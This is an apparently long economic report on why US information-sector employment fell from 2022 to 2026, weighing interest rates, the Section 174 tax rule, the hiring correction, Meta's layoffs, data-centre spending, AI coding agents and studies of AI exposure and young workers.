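Hiring the engineer creates $56,000 of value at an interest rate of 2 percent but loses $25,000 at 7 percent. The rate matters much less to an established company whose engineer will earn it $220,000 within a year. The present value of that income is about $216,000 at the lower rate and $206,000 at the higher one. Both exceed the engineer's pay, so this company hires either way. The example exaggerates the effect somewhat, because interest rates on long-term loans rose by less than the Federal Reserve's rate.

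Start-ups are also more exposed because many of them pay their staff with investors' money. According to the data company PitchBook, venture capital investment in American start-ups fell from roughly $340 billion in 2021 to roughly $170 billion in 2023. Start-ups that had planned to raise money every 18 months had to make their existing money last longer, and pay is usually their largest cost.

Large profitable companies such as Google and Meta can pay their staff out of revenue, so the direct effect on them was weaker. They still lost business when their customers ran short of money. In his email, Collison listed higher interest rates, smaller investment budgets and scarcer start-up funding among the changes Stripe faced. Start-ups also buy from web hosting and software companies.

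The timing of the fall in job postings is consistent with this account. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on how AI coding tools affect the software business, gives an index of postings for software developers. The index fell from 233.9 in February 2022, the month before the Federal Reserve's first rate increase, to 142.5 that November, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### The Section 174 tax change

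Section 174 of the US tax code governs how companies deduct research and development costs from their taxable profit. The Congressional Research Service (2020) found no major change to it between 1954 and 2017. For decades, companies could deduct the whole cost in the year they spent the money.

The 2017 tax law ended that option from 2022. Companies then had to spread the cost of research, including software development, over five years if the work was done in the United States and 15 years if it was done abroad. Congress made the change to offset the cost of tax cuts elsewhere in the law, and many people expected Congress to repeal the rule before it took effect. Cowx, Lester and Nessa (2025), in *The Consequences of Limiting the Tax Deductibility of R&D*, quote a manager at a materials company who admitted that the company had not planned for the change because it expected Congress to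 fix it.

The five years span six tax years because the rule treats all spending as if it was made halfway through the first year. The company deducts 10 percent in the first year, 20 percent in each of the next four and 10 percent in the sixth.

The Pragmatic Engineer's *Will US companies hire fewer engineers due to Section 174?*, an article in a newsletter for software engineers, illustrates the effect with a small software company that has $1 million of revenue and pays five developers $200,000 each. It has no other costs. Under the old rule, it deducted the full $1 million, had no taxable profit and paid no tax. Under the 2022 rule, it could deduct only $100,000 in the first year:

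(1,000,000 − 100,000) × 21% = $189,000

The company owes $189,000 in tax although it has spent all its revenue on pay. If its revenue and staff stay the same, the deductions build up and the tax falls to zero in the sixth year.

| Year under the 2022 rule | Deduction | Taxable profit | Tax at 21% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100,000 | $900,000 | $189,000 |
| 2 | $300,000 | $700,000 | $147,000 |
| 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $105,000 |
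| 4 | $700,000 | $300,000 | $63,000 |
| 5 | $900,000 | $100,000 | $21,000 |
| 6 | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 |

Over five years the company pays $525,000 that it would not have owed before. To cover the first year's tax, it could borrow, raise prices or employ four developers instead of five. With four, it would save $200,000 in pay and owe $193,200 in tax, so the saving would just cover the bill.

For a large company, the change mainly delays the tax savings. Cowx and colleagues calculate the effect for a company that spends $304 million on research in one year, the average in their sample. Under the old rule, it saved $63.8 million in tax immediately. Under the new one, it saves $6.4 million in the first year and the rest later, for a total present value of $53.0 million. The lasting loss is $10.8 million, less than 4 percent of the research budget. A company with plenty of cash can absorb that,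 but one without it may struggle to get through the first year.

Cowx and colleagues compared American companies whose financial year ended in December 2022, which the rule affected first, with companies whose year had ended one to three months earlier. The share of profit that the affected companies paid in tax rose by 9.6 to 10.9 percentage points, from an average of about 20 percent. Their research spending fell by about 4.5 percent relative to the average. It fell by 11.6 percent, or $18 billion in total, among the most research-intensive companies. Companies short of cash cut research, while the others mostly bought back fewer shares and invested less in buildings and equipment.

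The study measures spending, so it gives only a rough idea of how many jobs were involved. If the whole $18 billion had gone to salaries of $200,000, it would have paid for 90,000 jobs. The real number at these companies must be lower, because research budgets also pay for equipment and materials, and many of the jobs would have been in other industries, such as pharmaceuticals. But the study leaves out private companies, including most start-ups, which the rule probably hurt most.

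Quartz, a business news site, argued that the rule worked against the government's promise to bring jobs back to America. The rule probably contributed to the losses of 2023, when many companies had to pay the higher tax for the first time. But it is a poor explanation for the whole decline, since it reduced research by only about an eighth even among the most research-intensive companies.

Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic research costs in July 2025. The new law applies to tax years that began after December 31, 2024, and small businesses with average yearly receipts of up to $31 million also get relief for earlier years (Britton, 2025, *What will be the impact of Section 174 in 2026?*).

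The evidence that this led to more hiring is anecdotal. The House Ways and Means Committee (2025), whose Republican majority had helped write the law, quoted a report that Turing Labs, which had two software engineers in the US, planned to add five in the San Francisco area. A staffing agency in the same report said demand for American developers had risen 15 to 20 percent since early July. Job losses in the information sector accelerated in the following year, although employment there should have stabilised if the law had a large effect.

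### The start of the decline

The correction explains the start of the decline better than AI does. ChatGPT came out on the last day of the month in which employment peaked, and companies had already announced layoffs and hiring freezes before they could have replaced any staff with it.

Developer job postings show the sequence most clearly. *The Customer Is the Builder* puts the current index at 78.3, so it has fallen 155.6 points since February 2022. Of that fall, 91.4 points, or 59 percent, came before ChatGPT's release. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) makes the same point in its title about the wider group of occupations whose tasks AI could affect.

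The remaining 41 percent of the fall came after ChatGPT's release, but the index alone cannot show how much of it was due to AI. When ChatGPT was released, companies had only begun to reduce their staff, and the Federal Reserve kept raising interest rates until July 2023. If the index is the job site Indeed's, which starts at 100 in February 2020, developer postings are now about a fifth below their pre-pandemic level.

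### Whether the correction should have ended

If the fall in employment is a correction to the pandemic hiring boom, employment should level off or start growing again once companies have cut the excess jobs. Comparing the number of excess jobs with the number lost since the peak directly tests this explanation.

The size of the excess depends on what employment would have been without the boom. At its pre-pandemic pace of about 2,900 new jobs a month, the information sector would have had about 3,006,000 jobs in November 2022, 109,000 fewer than it did. If employment had instead stayed at its February 2020 level, the excess would be 205,000. Over-hiring, measured this way, can therefore account for 29 to 55 percent of the 376,000 jobs lost since the peak.

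The pace of the losses fits a correction after the hiring boom only until November 2025. The yearly loss shrank until then, as it should when an excess runs out, but roughly tripled over the following year. By then, the Federal Reserve had lowered its main rate to between 3.5 and 3.75 percent (in December 2025), and companies could again deduct their developers' pay in full in the year they paid it. Both changes should have slowed the decline.

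Wolf Street writes that professional and business services also over-hired in 2021 and 2022 and then corrected the excess. Employment in the sector reached a low in October 2025 and grew by 269,000 over the next twelve months. Job losses in the information sector sped up instead, which is hard to explain if they came from the same kind of correction.

One possible defense of the explanation is that the comparison with early 2020 is unfair, because telecommunications was going to shrink anyway. If telecommunications had kept shrinking at its average pace since 2015, it would account for about 140,000 of the 171,000 jobs that the IT sector has lost since February 2020. Excluding those losses, the sector is only slightly smaller than before the pandemic.

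This reply explains the low level of employment well, but the recent losses less well. In the year to October 2026, hosting, publishing and broadcasting together lost about 65,000 jobs, more than half of the sector's total losses. None of these industries as a whole was in steady long-term decline, although newspapers had been losing jobs.

Another reply is that large companies take years to undo a hiring boom. Richter describes continuous turnover, in which these companies dismiss some people and hire others with different skills. Google, for example, had removed 35 percent of its managers of small teams by August 2025. But if a company replaces the people it dismisses, its headcount stays the same, as Alphabet's did, so this kind of turnover does not explain why the sector has fewer jobs.

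Meta's recent history is also hard to describe as a delayed correction. The company cut its staff to about 67,000 by the end of 2023, then expanded to 78,865 by the end of 2025, according to Meta. In May 2026 it announced another large reduction. Meta (2026) reported 75,472 employees at the end of June, a count that still included most of the roughly 8,000 people affected by the cuts. Without them, the company would be close to its late 2023 size. Meta had already shed much of its pandemic excess before choosing to grow again, so the 2026 cuts need a different explanation. Weak demand doesn't explain them, since Meta's revenue in the quarter ending in June was 28 percent higher than a year earlier.

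Job losses tripled in 2026, after interest rates had come down, so the cost of borrowing does not explain the increase. It could explain a permanently smaller sector, because a rate of 3.5 percent is still far above the near-zero rates of 2021, and start-ups that were viable only with nearly free money remain unviable.

Other companies may have problems unrelated to the pandemic or AI. In an August 2026 opinion piece for TechRadar, *The AI layoff narrative is missing the real story*, Murad Salikhov argued that talk of AI was hiding structural problems at financial technology companies, which had cut almost 10,000 jobs worldwide that year. Many of those companies are probably classified under finance, so their cuts are weak evidence about the information sector.

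*The Customer Is the Builder* provides the best evidence that the correction has ended, at least in software. Software publishers employed 652,900 people in August 2026, 1.7 percent fewer than at their peak of 664,300 in November 2022, and job postings for developers have risen by 16 percent since January 2025. A defender of the correction explanation could say that software has stabilised, as the explanation predicts, and that the IT sector is now shrinking for other reasons.

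But the same figures limit what the correction can explain. Software publishing, the industry that best fits the over-hiring explanation, has hardly shrunk. It has lost 11,400 jobs since the peak, about 3 percent of the sector's total loss. Most of the excess must therefore have been elsewhere in the sector, for example at hosting companies, search engines, social networks and streaming services.

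There is also some direct evidence of another cause, AI coding assistants. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) found that companies hired 7.6 percent fewer technical workers a year after a scheduled contract review, which the study used to trace the adoption of GitHub Copilot. The study checked for budget cycles and general hiring freezes, the most obvious signs of a correction, and neither explained the difference. But the effect was small, at less than 0.2 percent of a company's workforce per quarter, or under 0.8 percent a year, compared with the information sector's yearly loss of about 4 percent.

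## Two ways AI could reduce the sector's jobs

AI can reduce employment by doing people's work, which is displacement. It can also reduce employment when companies spend money on data centres and chips instead of salaries. News reports often merge the two. Kumar attributes the sector's decline to AI, then writes that Meta, Oracle and Microsoft have announced layoffs while redirecting investment towards AI. The layoffs statement concerns budgets, and it could be true even if AI had not taken over any tasks at those companies.

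### Why higher productivity can cut or raise employment

Suppose 100 programmers write custom software and AI raises each one's output by half. The same amount of software then takes only 67 programmers. But the software also costs less to make, and if competition lowers its price in proportion, by a third, customers order more.

How much more depends on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly purchases respond to price. At an elasticity of 1, customers spend the same total as before and get one and a half times as much software for it. In general, sales are multiplied by 1.5 to the power of the elasticity. Since each programmer now produces 1.5 times as much, the number needed is:

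100 × 1.5^elasticity ÷ 1.5 = 100 × 1.5^(elasticity − 1)

| Elasticity of demand | Software sold (before: 100) | Programmers employed (before: 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 122 | 82 |
| 1 | 150 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 184 | 122 |

The calculation assumes that programmers' pay is the only cost of software, that the AI is free and that customers get the whole saving. It also assumes that programmers' pay does not change and that the elasticity is the same at every price.

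More realistic assumptions about costs make job losses more likely. If half the price covers things that AI does not make cheaper, such as servers and sales staff, the price falls by only 17 percent. At an elasticity of 1.5, customers then buy 31 percent more, which is enough work for 88 programmers. Employment would grow only if the elasticity were above about 2.2. If the company keeps the saving as profit, price and sales stay the same and 67 programmers remain.

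The elasticity can also change as a market matures. Economist James Bessen found that machines automated 98 percent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth during the 19th century, yet the number of weavers grew because cheaper cloth attracted so many buyers. Once people had most of the cloth they wanted, further productivity gains cut jobs.

The information sector probably contains both situations. A telephone company's customers will not call its helpline more often just because the calls cost less to answer, so automating them reduces employment. But many businesses want much more software than they can afford. Employment at software publishers is only 1.7 percent below its 2022 peak, which is equally consistent with an elasticity close to the break-even point and with AI having barely raised output per programmer.

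### What coding agents can do

A coding agent is an AI system that takes a written instruction, writes the code, runs it and corrects its own errors. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures such agents by their "time horizon". This is the number of hours a skilled person would need for a task that the agent completes half the time.

The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimate that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people who tried them.

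METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026), a writer on the forum LessWrong, recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. But if the human times were all too long or too short by as much as one person usually differs from another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. The 27-hour figure could then be as low as 12 hours or as high as 62.

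AI agents do worse on work that no test can check. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that developers train models by rewarding correct answers, which is easy when a computer can check the answer and hard when the result takes months to judge. Programmers do both kinds of work, since they write functions that a test can check and also decide which product to build.

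The rewriting of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, is a well-documented example of what agents can do. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code in the programming language Zig and kept having memory errors. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator used agents to move it to Rust in 11 days in May 2026. Rust's compiler rejects many such errors.

Jarred Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, how to translate each pattern from one language to the other. After a trial on three files, up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once on all 1,448. One copy wrote each piece of code, and two others, which had not seen its reasoning, looked for reasons it was wrong. The first complete version did not compile. Claude fixed about 16,000 compiler errors and then the failing tests, until every test passed on all six platforms.

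The computing would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that the work would have taken three engineers who knew the program a year. At $200,000 each, they would have cost $600,000, so the agents cut the cost by roughly 70 percent. The new version fixed 128 old errors. Users later found 19 new ones, which have all since been fixed.

Yet the project did not replace three engineers. Sumner writes that the team would never have done the rewrite by hand, because it would have stopped other improvements for a year. This is an example of elastic demand, since the lower cost created work that nobody would otherwise have paid for.

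The rewrite also began with two advantages that most software projects lack. The old program specified exactly what the new one had to do, and an existing set of tests made over a million checks automatically. Sumner also works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and sells the model used in the rewrite.

### Why review and specification limit the saving

An agent that works quickly does not save its user the same amount of time, because someone has to explain the task and check the result. Take a task that a programmer could do by hand in 8 hours. Explaining it to an agent takes 1 hour and checking the result takes 1.5 hours. If the agent succeeds half the time, and the programmer otherwise does the task by hand, the average is:

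1 + 1.5 + 0.5 × 8 = 6.5 hours

That saves 19 percent. An agent that succeeds nine times out of ten cuts the average to 3.3 hours, a saving of 59 percent. A perfect agent would still leave the 2.5 hours of explaining and checking, unless the programmer trusted it enough to skip some of the checks.

Programmers also attend meetings, talk to customers and decide what to build. If tasks like this one fill 40 percent of the working week, cutting the time they take by 59 percent frees about a quarter of the week and raises total output by 31 percent. That is well below the 50 percent in the earlier example, even with an agent that almost always succeeds.

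More capable agents will reduce the time people spend on checking, as the reviewing copies of Claude did in the Bun project. They can also work out some of what is needed from existing code and documents, which leaves people less to explain. The limit is therefore not fixed, but it is one reason employment can change slowly while test results improve quickly.

### Meta's attempt to replace staff with agents

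Meta tried to reorganise around AI agents in 2026, and leaked documents describe the attempt in unusual detail. According to the Reuters investigation *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), executives began planning "Project OT", short for Organisation Transformation, in January. Small groups of employees would supervise agents that did much of the daily work. Executives explored shrinking many teams by as much as 60 percent, through both layoffs and transfers to new units. They planned two rounds of changes, for May and November.

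On May 20, Meta laid off about 8,000 people, roughly 10 percent of its staff. It had called off planning for the November cuts the night before. In June, Zuckerberg told employees that the company had made mistakes in reshaping its workforce around AI and expected no more company-wide layoffs that year, according to IANS's *Zuckerberg rules out more Meta layoffs in 2026* (2026).

Meta's internal figures suggest that the larger cuts would not have worked. Cornelißen (2026), in *220 Prozent mehr Code, 36 Prozent mehr Features*, an article on a German AI news site, lists four year-on-year changes from the Reuters report:

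| Measure at Meta | Change over a year |
|---|---|
| Code changes to internal platforms and infrastructure | +220% |
| Changes that reached users as new or improved features | +36% |
| Major technical and security incidents | +40% |
| Time staff spent fixing those incidents | +70% |

A team that loses 60 percent of its members has to produce 2.5 times as much per person to keep up. If AI caused the entire 36 percent increase in features, and staff numbers had otherwise stayed the same, Meta could have kept its earlier output with this many fewer people:

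1 − 1 ÷ 1.36 ≈ 26%

The extra time spent on incidents would reduce that figure. Features also differ in size, so counting them is a crude measure of output. Even so, the figures are strong evidence that AI can replace fewer people than the amount of code it writes would suggest. They are also evidence that AI had some effect, since a 36 percent increase is large for a company whose headcount had hardly changed.

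Some of the damage came from the reorganisation. Around the time of the layoffs, Meta moved 20 to 30 percent of the engineers in its infrastructure and product teams to labelling data for AI training, according to *The Pulse*, an issue of the Pragmatic Engineer newsletter (Orosz, 2026). Some teams shrank by 30 to 40 percent, lost people who knew their systems well and struggled with the workload. In one security failure, anyone could take over an Instagram account by asking Meta's AI bot to change the account's email address.

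Meta's explanation of Project OT combines both ways AI can reduce jobs. According to *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (Stan, 2026), the company described the project as a year-long effort to cut costs, redesign teams and move staff to priorities such as producing training data.

### Whether layoffs could pay for the data centres

Meta expects capital spending of $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026, about twice as much as in 2025 (Gerut, 2026, *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*). It had spent a little over $85 billion by the end of September (The Straits Times, 2026, *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race*). To reach its forecast, it would have to spend $50 billion to $60 billion in the last three months of the year, compared with $35 billion in the previous three.

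In January 2026 Amazon announced 16,000 corporate job cuts, which it said would remove layers of management and bureaucracy. In February it forecast that it would spend about $200 billion that year. Microsoft cut about 15,000 jobs between May and July 2025, citing similar reasons and a changing market. It spent $72 billion on capital projects in the second half of that year.

Oracle, which sells databases and cloud computing, is smaller than the other three and depends more on borrowed money. In December 2025 it forecast capital spending of about $50 billion for the financial year to May 2026. It began laying off thousands of people in March 2026, the same month it told investors that AI coding tools allowed it to use smaller development teams. TD Cowen, an investment bank, had estimated in January that cutting 20,000 to 30,000 jobs would free $8 billion to $10 billion.

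The next table compares a year's saving with a year's capital spending. For Meta, Amazon and Microsoft, the savings are based on a cost of $400,000 a year per job, close to the median pay at Meta. That figure is probably too high for Amazon and Microsoft, in which case the table overstates their savings.

| Company | Job cuts | Saving per year | Capital spending per year | Saving as share of spending |
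|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 8,000 (May 2026) | $3.2 billion | $140 billion (2026, middle of forecast) | 2% |
| Amazon | 16,000 (January 2026) | $6.4 billion | $200 billion (2026 forecast) | 3% |
| Microsoft | 15,000 (May to July 2025) | $6.0 billion | $145 billion (pace of late 2025) | 4% |
| Oracle | 20,000 to 30,000 (TD Cowen's scenario) | $8–10 billion | $50 billion (forecast, year to May 2026) | 16–20% |

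The saving from layoffs at Meta pays for about eight days of the company's capital spending. Even dismissing all of its roughly 75,000 employees would save only $30 billion, about a fifth of its planned capital spending. Layoffs cannot be the main source of money for data centres at Meta, Amazon or Microsoft. At Oracle, they could contribute significantly if the cuts were as large as in TD Cowen's scenario.

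The same is true of the industry as a whole. Melissa Otto of S&P Global, whose forecast Gerut quotes, expects technology companies to spend $790 billion on infrastructure in 2026, up from $404 billion in 2025. The information sector lost 109,000 jobs in the year to November. At $200,000 each, those jobs would have cost $22 billion, or less than 6 percent of the increase in spending. At that rate, everyone still working in the sector would be paid about $550 billion in total, which is also less than the infrastructure spending expected for 2026.

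Layoffs do more to offset the effect of equipment spending on profit than on cash, because companies deduct pay from profit in the year they pay it but spread the cost of equipment over its useful life, which Meta puts at five and a half years for servers. A $100 server therefore lowers the first year's profit by about $18, while cutting pay by $100 raises it by the full $100. Meta's saving of $3.2 billion offsets the first-year deduction for about $17.6 billion of servers, which is equal to an eighth of its capital spending for the year.

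Meta had reason to worry about its profits. Meta (2026) reported that its operating margin, the share of revenue left after running costs, fell from 40 percent in the third quarter of 2025 to 20 percent a year later. Without a $9.9 billion charge for a legal settlement, the margin would have been about 35 percent. The layoffs save about $0.8 billion a quarter, or 1.2 percent of revenue, so without both the charge and the layoffs, the margin would have been closer to 34 percent.

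Meta was also short of cash. Its free cash flow, the cash its business generates minus capital spending, fell from $10.6 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to minus $2.1 billion in the same quarter of 2026, Gerut reports. The layoffs reduced the shortfall by less than $0.8 billion, because Meta pays its staff partly in shares. To raise more money, the company is shifting investment away from its virtual reality division and creating a class of non-voting shares, which it can sell without weakening Zuckerberg's control.

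Companies may also cut jobs to reassure investors that they can control their costs. This is plausible at Meta, where some investors were asking what the company had to show for its AI spending. The motive is hard to prove because managers rarely state it, and a falling share price would put pressure on a company to cut costs even if it weren't building data centres. But the size of the savings fits this explanation better than the idea that layoffs fund the spending. Savings worth 2 percent of capital spending add little to what a company can build, but they can matter to investors who judge the company by its margin.

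Capital spending can also reduce employment without layoffs. A manager with a fixed budget who has to pay for AI computing may leave vacancies unfilled. Investors who put money into AI companies have less for other start-ups, and businesses that buy AI services may spend less on other software. None of this appears in a comparison of layoffs with capital spending, so the indirect effect on the sector could be larger than the table suggests.

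### Jobs that the spending creates

The same spending pays for work in other industries. Builders and electricians construct the data centres, and manufacturers make the chips, servers, transformers, switchgear and cooling equipment. The payroll survey counts these jobs in construction and manufacturing, so when a company moves money from programmers' salaries to a new data centre, employment can fall in the information sector and rise elsewhere.

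Manufacturers added 19,000 jobs in October 2026, largely because of AI infrastructure construction, according to *Job Market Shows Signs of Strength as Hiring Picks Up* (Rainey, 2026). At that pace, manufacturing would offset the information sector's yearly job loss in about six months. However, the gain may be due to chance. Manufacturing has about 8 percent of American jobs, so the rule of thumb used earlier for the information sector gives a margin of error of roughly 35,000 jobs.

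Many of the jobs are outside the United States, since factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced chips. Construction jobs at each site end when the building is finished, and running a data centre takes far fewer people than building one. The information sector has benefited little so far. The industry that includes data centre operators lost 25,900 jobs in the year to October 2026, during the largest building programme in its history.

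Few people who lose jobs in the information sector are likely to take the new ones. A former customer service representative cannot start work as an electrician without years of training. The losses and gains may roughly cancel out in total employment and still leave many people worse off.

### How to tell the two apart

Displacement and crowding out by capital spending should leave different traces in the data.

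| Question | If AI does the work | If AI takes the money |
|---|---|---|
| Which jobs shrink? | Jobs made up of tasks that AI does well, such as coding and customer support | Jobs that managers can most easily do without, whatever AI can do |
| Which employers cut? | Any that use AI, including those with no data centres | Mainly those that pay for data centres |
| What happens to output per worker? | It rises, because output holds up with fewer people | It rises less, because some work goes undone |
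| Do jobs return if spending slows? | No | Some do |

Orosz reports that Meta laid off about 10 percent of its engineers, the same proportion as in the whole company. If AI agents had mainly taken over programming, Meta should have laid off a larger share of its engineers than of its other staff. The equal proportions are only weak evidence against displacement, because AI can also do some of the work of recruiters, lawyers and marketing staff.

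The distribution of job losses across industries is evidence against crowding out as the main cause. Telecommunications and film together account for 47 percent of the information sector's loss in the year to October 2026, and few companies in those industries are large builders of AI data centres. Most of these builders' workplaces in the sector are probably in software publishing, hosting, search and social networks. The categories that contain these industries account for the other half of the loss, and other causes must explain part of that.

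Output per worker in the information sector has risen. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which calculates American GDP, found that the sector's inflation-adjusted output grew between 2022 and 2025 while its employment fell. But output per worker was also growing quickly in the 2010s, before generative AI, partly because the official statistics count faster connections and better software as additional output.

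The increase needed to explain the recent job losses is also small. Employment fell by about 3.8 percent in the year to November 2026. If output had stayed the same, output per worker would have risen by:

1 ÷ (1 − 0.038) − 1 ≈ 4%

A 4 percent increase is not unusual for this sector, so displacement on this scale could easily go unnoticed in the productivity figures. Crowding out can also raise output per worker, since companies tend to drop their least valuable projects first and new data centres bring in revenue with few staff. Productivity figures for detailed industries such as software publishing come out only once a year, and those for 2026, when job losses accelerated, will not be available until 2027.

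Otto expects infrastructure spending to rise to $1.2 trillion in 2027, so it is unlikely to become clear soon whether jobs would return if spending slowed. Meta's decision in May is the nearest thing to a test. If the company had planned its November layoffs mainly to pay for data centres, the case for them would have strengthened during the year, as its cash flow turned negative and it raised the lower end of its spending forecast. Instead it dropped them when internal data suggested that the agents were not producing the gains it had hoped for. That fits a plan for layoffs that assumed AI would do the work, but it is not conclusive, because employees were also in open revolt and, as Stan notes, Reuters could not establish why Zuckerberg changed course.

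## What studies of AI and employment have found

The sector's employment figures show how many jobs disappeared, but not how many would have disappeared without AI. Researchers try to estimate this by comparing workers or companies that AI should affect strongly with others that it should affect little. Several of these comparisons suggest that young people are finding it harder to enter jobs that AI can partly do. Researchers have found much less evidence of job losses across the whole labour market.

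### How researchers try to isolate AI's effect

Most studies start with an AI exposure score, which rates how many of an occupation's tasks current AI could do or speed up. The most widely used score comes from Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock, who published it in the journal *Science* in 2024. People and OpenAI's model GPT-4 judged whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes. A task counts fully if the model could do this alone, and half if it would need extra software:

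exposure = (directly exposed tasks + 0.5 × tasks exposed with extra software) ÷ all tasks

Tasks that need extra software count half, so an occupation with 20 tasks, of which 6 are directly exposed and 8 need extra software, scores (6 + 4) ÷ 20 = 0.5. The score does not measure whether anyone uses AI for those tasks, or whether doing them faster leads to job losses.

Other scores use records of what people ask AI to do. Anthropic publishes an index of requests to Claude, sorted by the occupation they relate to. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) combines this index with theoretical scores in a measure called "observed exposure". An occupation scores higher if people use AI for its tasks at work, if the AI does the tasks instead of helping with them, and if those tasks make up more of the job. The usage data cover only Claude, not other companies' models.

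*AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026) compared the *Science* score with Anthropic's usage index. Only about half of the jobs in the most exposed fifth on one measure were also in the most exposed fifth on the other. But more than 98 percent of programming jobs were in the most exposed fifth on both measures.

Researchers then compare changes in employment. Suppose employment in exposed occupations falls from 100 to 95 after the release of ChatGPT, while employment in other occupations rises from 100 to 103. The estimated effect is:

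(95 − 100) − (103 − 100) = −8

This method is called difference-in-differences. It gives the effect of AI only if both groups would have grown at the same rate without AI, which nobody can observe. If higher interest rates hurt software companies more than restaurants, the estimated effect of AI will wrongly include that difference.

Comparing jobs within the same firm rules out some of these other causes. If a company loses customers and cuts all its staff by 5 percent, jobs exposed to AI shrink at the same rate as other jobs, and the comparison shows no effect. But the comparison cannot rule out a cause that affects only some occupations, such as the tax rule on software development.

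Other studies compare companies that adopt AI with companies that do not. This measures AI's effect on employment more directly, but companies choose whether to adopt it. A company that buys AI tools may be growing fast or under pressure to cut costs, and either would affect its hiring even without AI.

Most researchers use November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, as their starting date, but agents that can complete hours of programming work are much more recent. A study that ends in 2024 therefore measures the effect of chatbots and cannot show how agents affected employment in 2026.

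### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence that AI affects employment comes from ADP, a payroll processor. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at the same set of companies. The paper's August 2026 version includes data up to June.

They divided occupations into five groups by exposure. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11 percent between November 2022 and June 2026. In the other three groups it grew by about 10 percent. For every 100 young people in exposed jobs at the start, there were now 89, compared with 110 if those jobs had kept pace:

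1 − 89 ÷ 110 ≈ 19%

The gap has continued to widen from 15 percent in July 2025. It is a difference between two groups, not the number of jobs lost to AI. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample fell by only about 2 percent, because growth in less exposed jobs offset most of the decline in more exposed ones. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of jobs grew by about 4 percent, compared with 6 percent for the whole sample.

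The gap came from companies hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs. Those already in these jobs did not leave or lose them more often than before. This pattern resembles the information sector's decline up to 2025, but not the faster decline of 2026, which came from layoffs.

The strongest sign that AI is involved is that young workers' employment fell in occupations where Claude mostly did tasks, but not in those where it mostly helped people do them. Anthropic's index separates these two kinds of use. Young workers' employment fell by about 10 percentage points for each standard deviation (a typical difference between occupations) in the first kind. The effect shrank steadily with age. Higher interest rates would not obviously produce this pattern.

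The paper also groups states by how much their residents use Claude. Young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs fell by about 19 percent in the states with the highest use and fell least in the states with the lowest. This comparison is weaker evidence because states that use AI heavily probably also have more technology companies.

One of the result's three main weaknesses is that jobs exposed to AI usually require a degree, so anything that hurts graduates can look like an effect of AI. In the main statistical test by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. When they adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap halved to 9 points and was only weakly significant. They point out that this adjustment may remove part of AI's effect, since AI is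 good at the kind of knowledge people learn at college, and they treat the two figures as a range.

The within-firm comparison has also become less reliable. The main estimates in earlier versions of the study adjusted for company-wide changes and were 13 percent in July 2025 and 16 percent that September. After the researchers improved their data processing, the adjusted estimates still had the same direction but depended more on which companies were included. The 19 percent figure is not directly comparable with the earlier ones because it does not adjust for company-wide changes.

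Finally, the ADP companies are larger than average and have a higher share of exposed jobs than the economy as a whole. The authors checked their result against the American Community Survey, a large Census Bureau household survey. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed jobs was 13 percentage points in the ADP data but only 2 points in the survey, and the 2-point gap could be due to chance.

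The two sources agree much better for the industries relevant to IT employment. In professional, information and financial services, the gap was 23 points in the ADP data and 21 points in the survey, with a margin of error of about 14 points. Most of the disagreement was in education, health and public administration. The evidence for weaker entry-level employment is therefore fairly strong in white-collar industries, though these industries together are far larger than the information sector.

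The pattern also extends beyond technology companies. Excluding all companies in the information sector and computer systems design made the result only slightly smaller. This counts against the idea that a slump in technology companies caused the gap. It also means that most of the evidence comes from outside the IT sector, whose decline this report examines.

### New graduates in 2026

Two papers from September 2026 examine recent graduates and seem to disagree. *Graduating into Disruption*, a Census Bureau working paper, compares graduates by what they studied. For new graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 percent. Earnings fell partly because graduates took jobs in lower-paying sectors.

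In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the official household survey to study unemployment in June, July and August 2026. They chose the summer because graduates' unemployment is especially high then, and 2026 because it may be the first year in which workplaces used enough AI for an effect to show. Recent graduates' unemployment did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without a degree.

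Also counting people who had stopped searching but still wanted a job added nearly 2 percentage points to the graduates' unemployment rate, but again there was no significant increase in 2026.

Both papers may be right. A computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop earns less and works outside the technology industry, but is not unemployed. The papers also cover different groups of graduates. If a fifth of all graduates had studied the most exposed subjects, a fall of 5 percentage points in that group's employment rate would lower the rate for all graduates by only 1 point. The household survey includes too few recent graduates to reliably detect a change that small.

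The Census Bureau result is the more informative of the two for the information sector because it shows people moving to other sectors, but it does not show why the information sector hired fewer of them.

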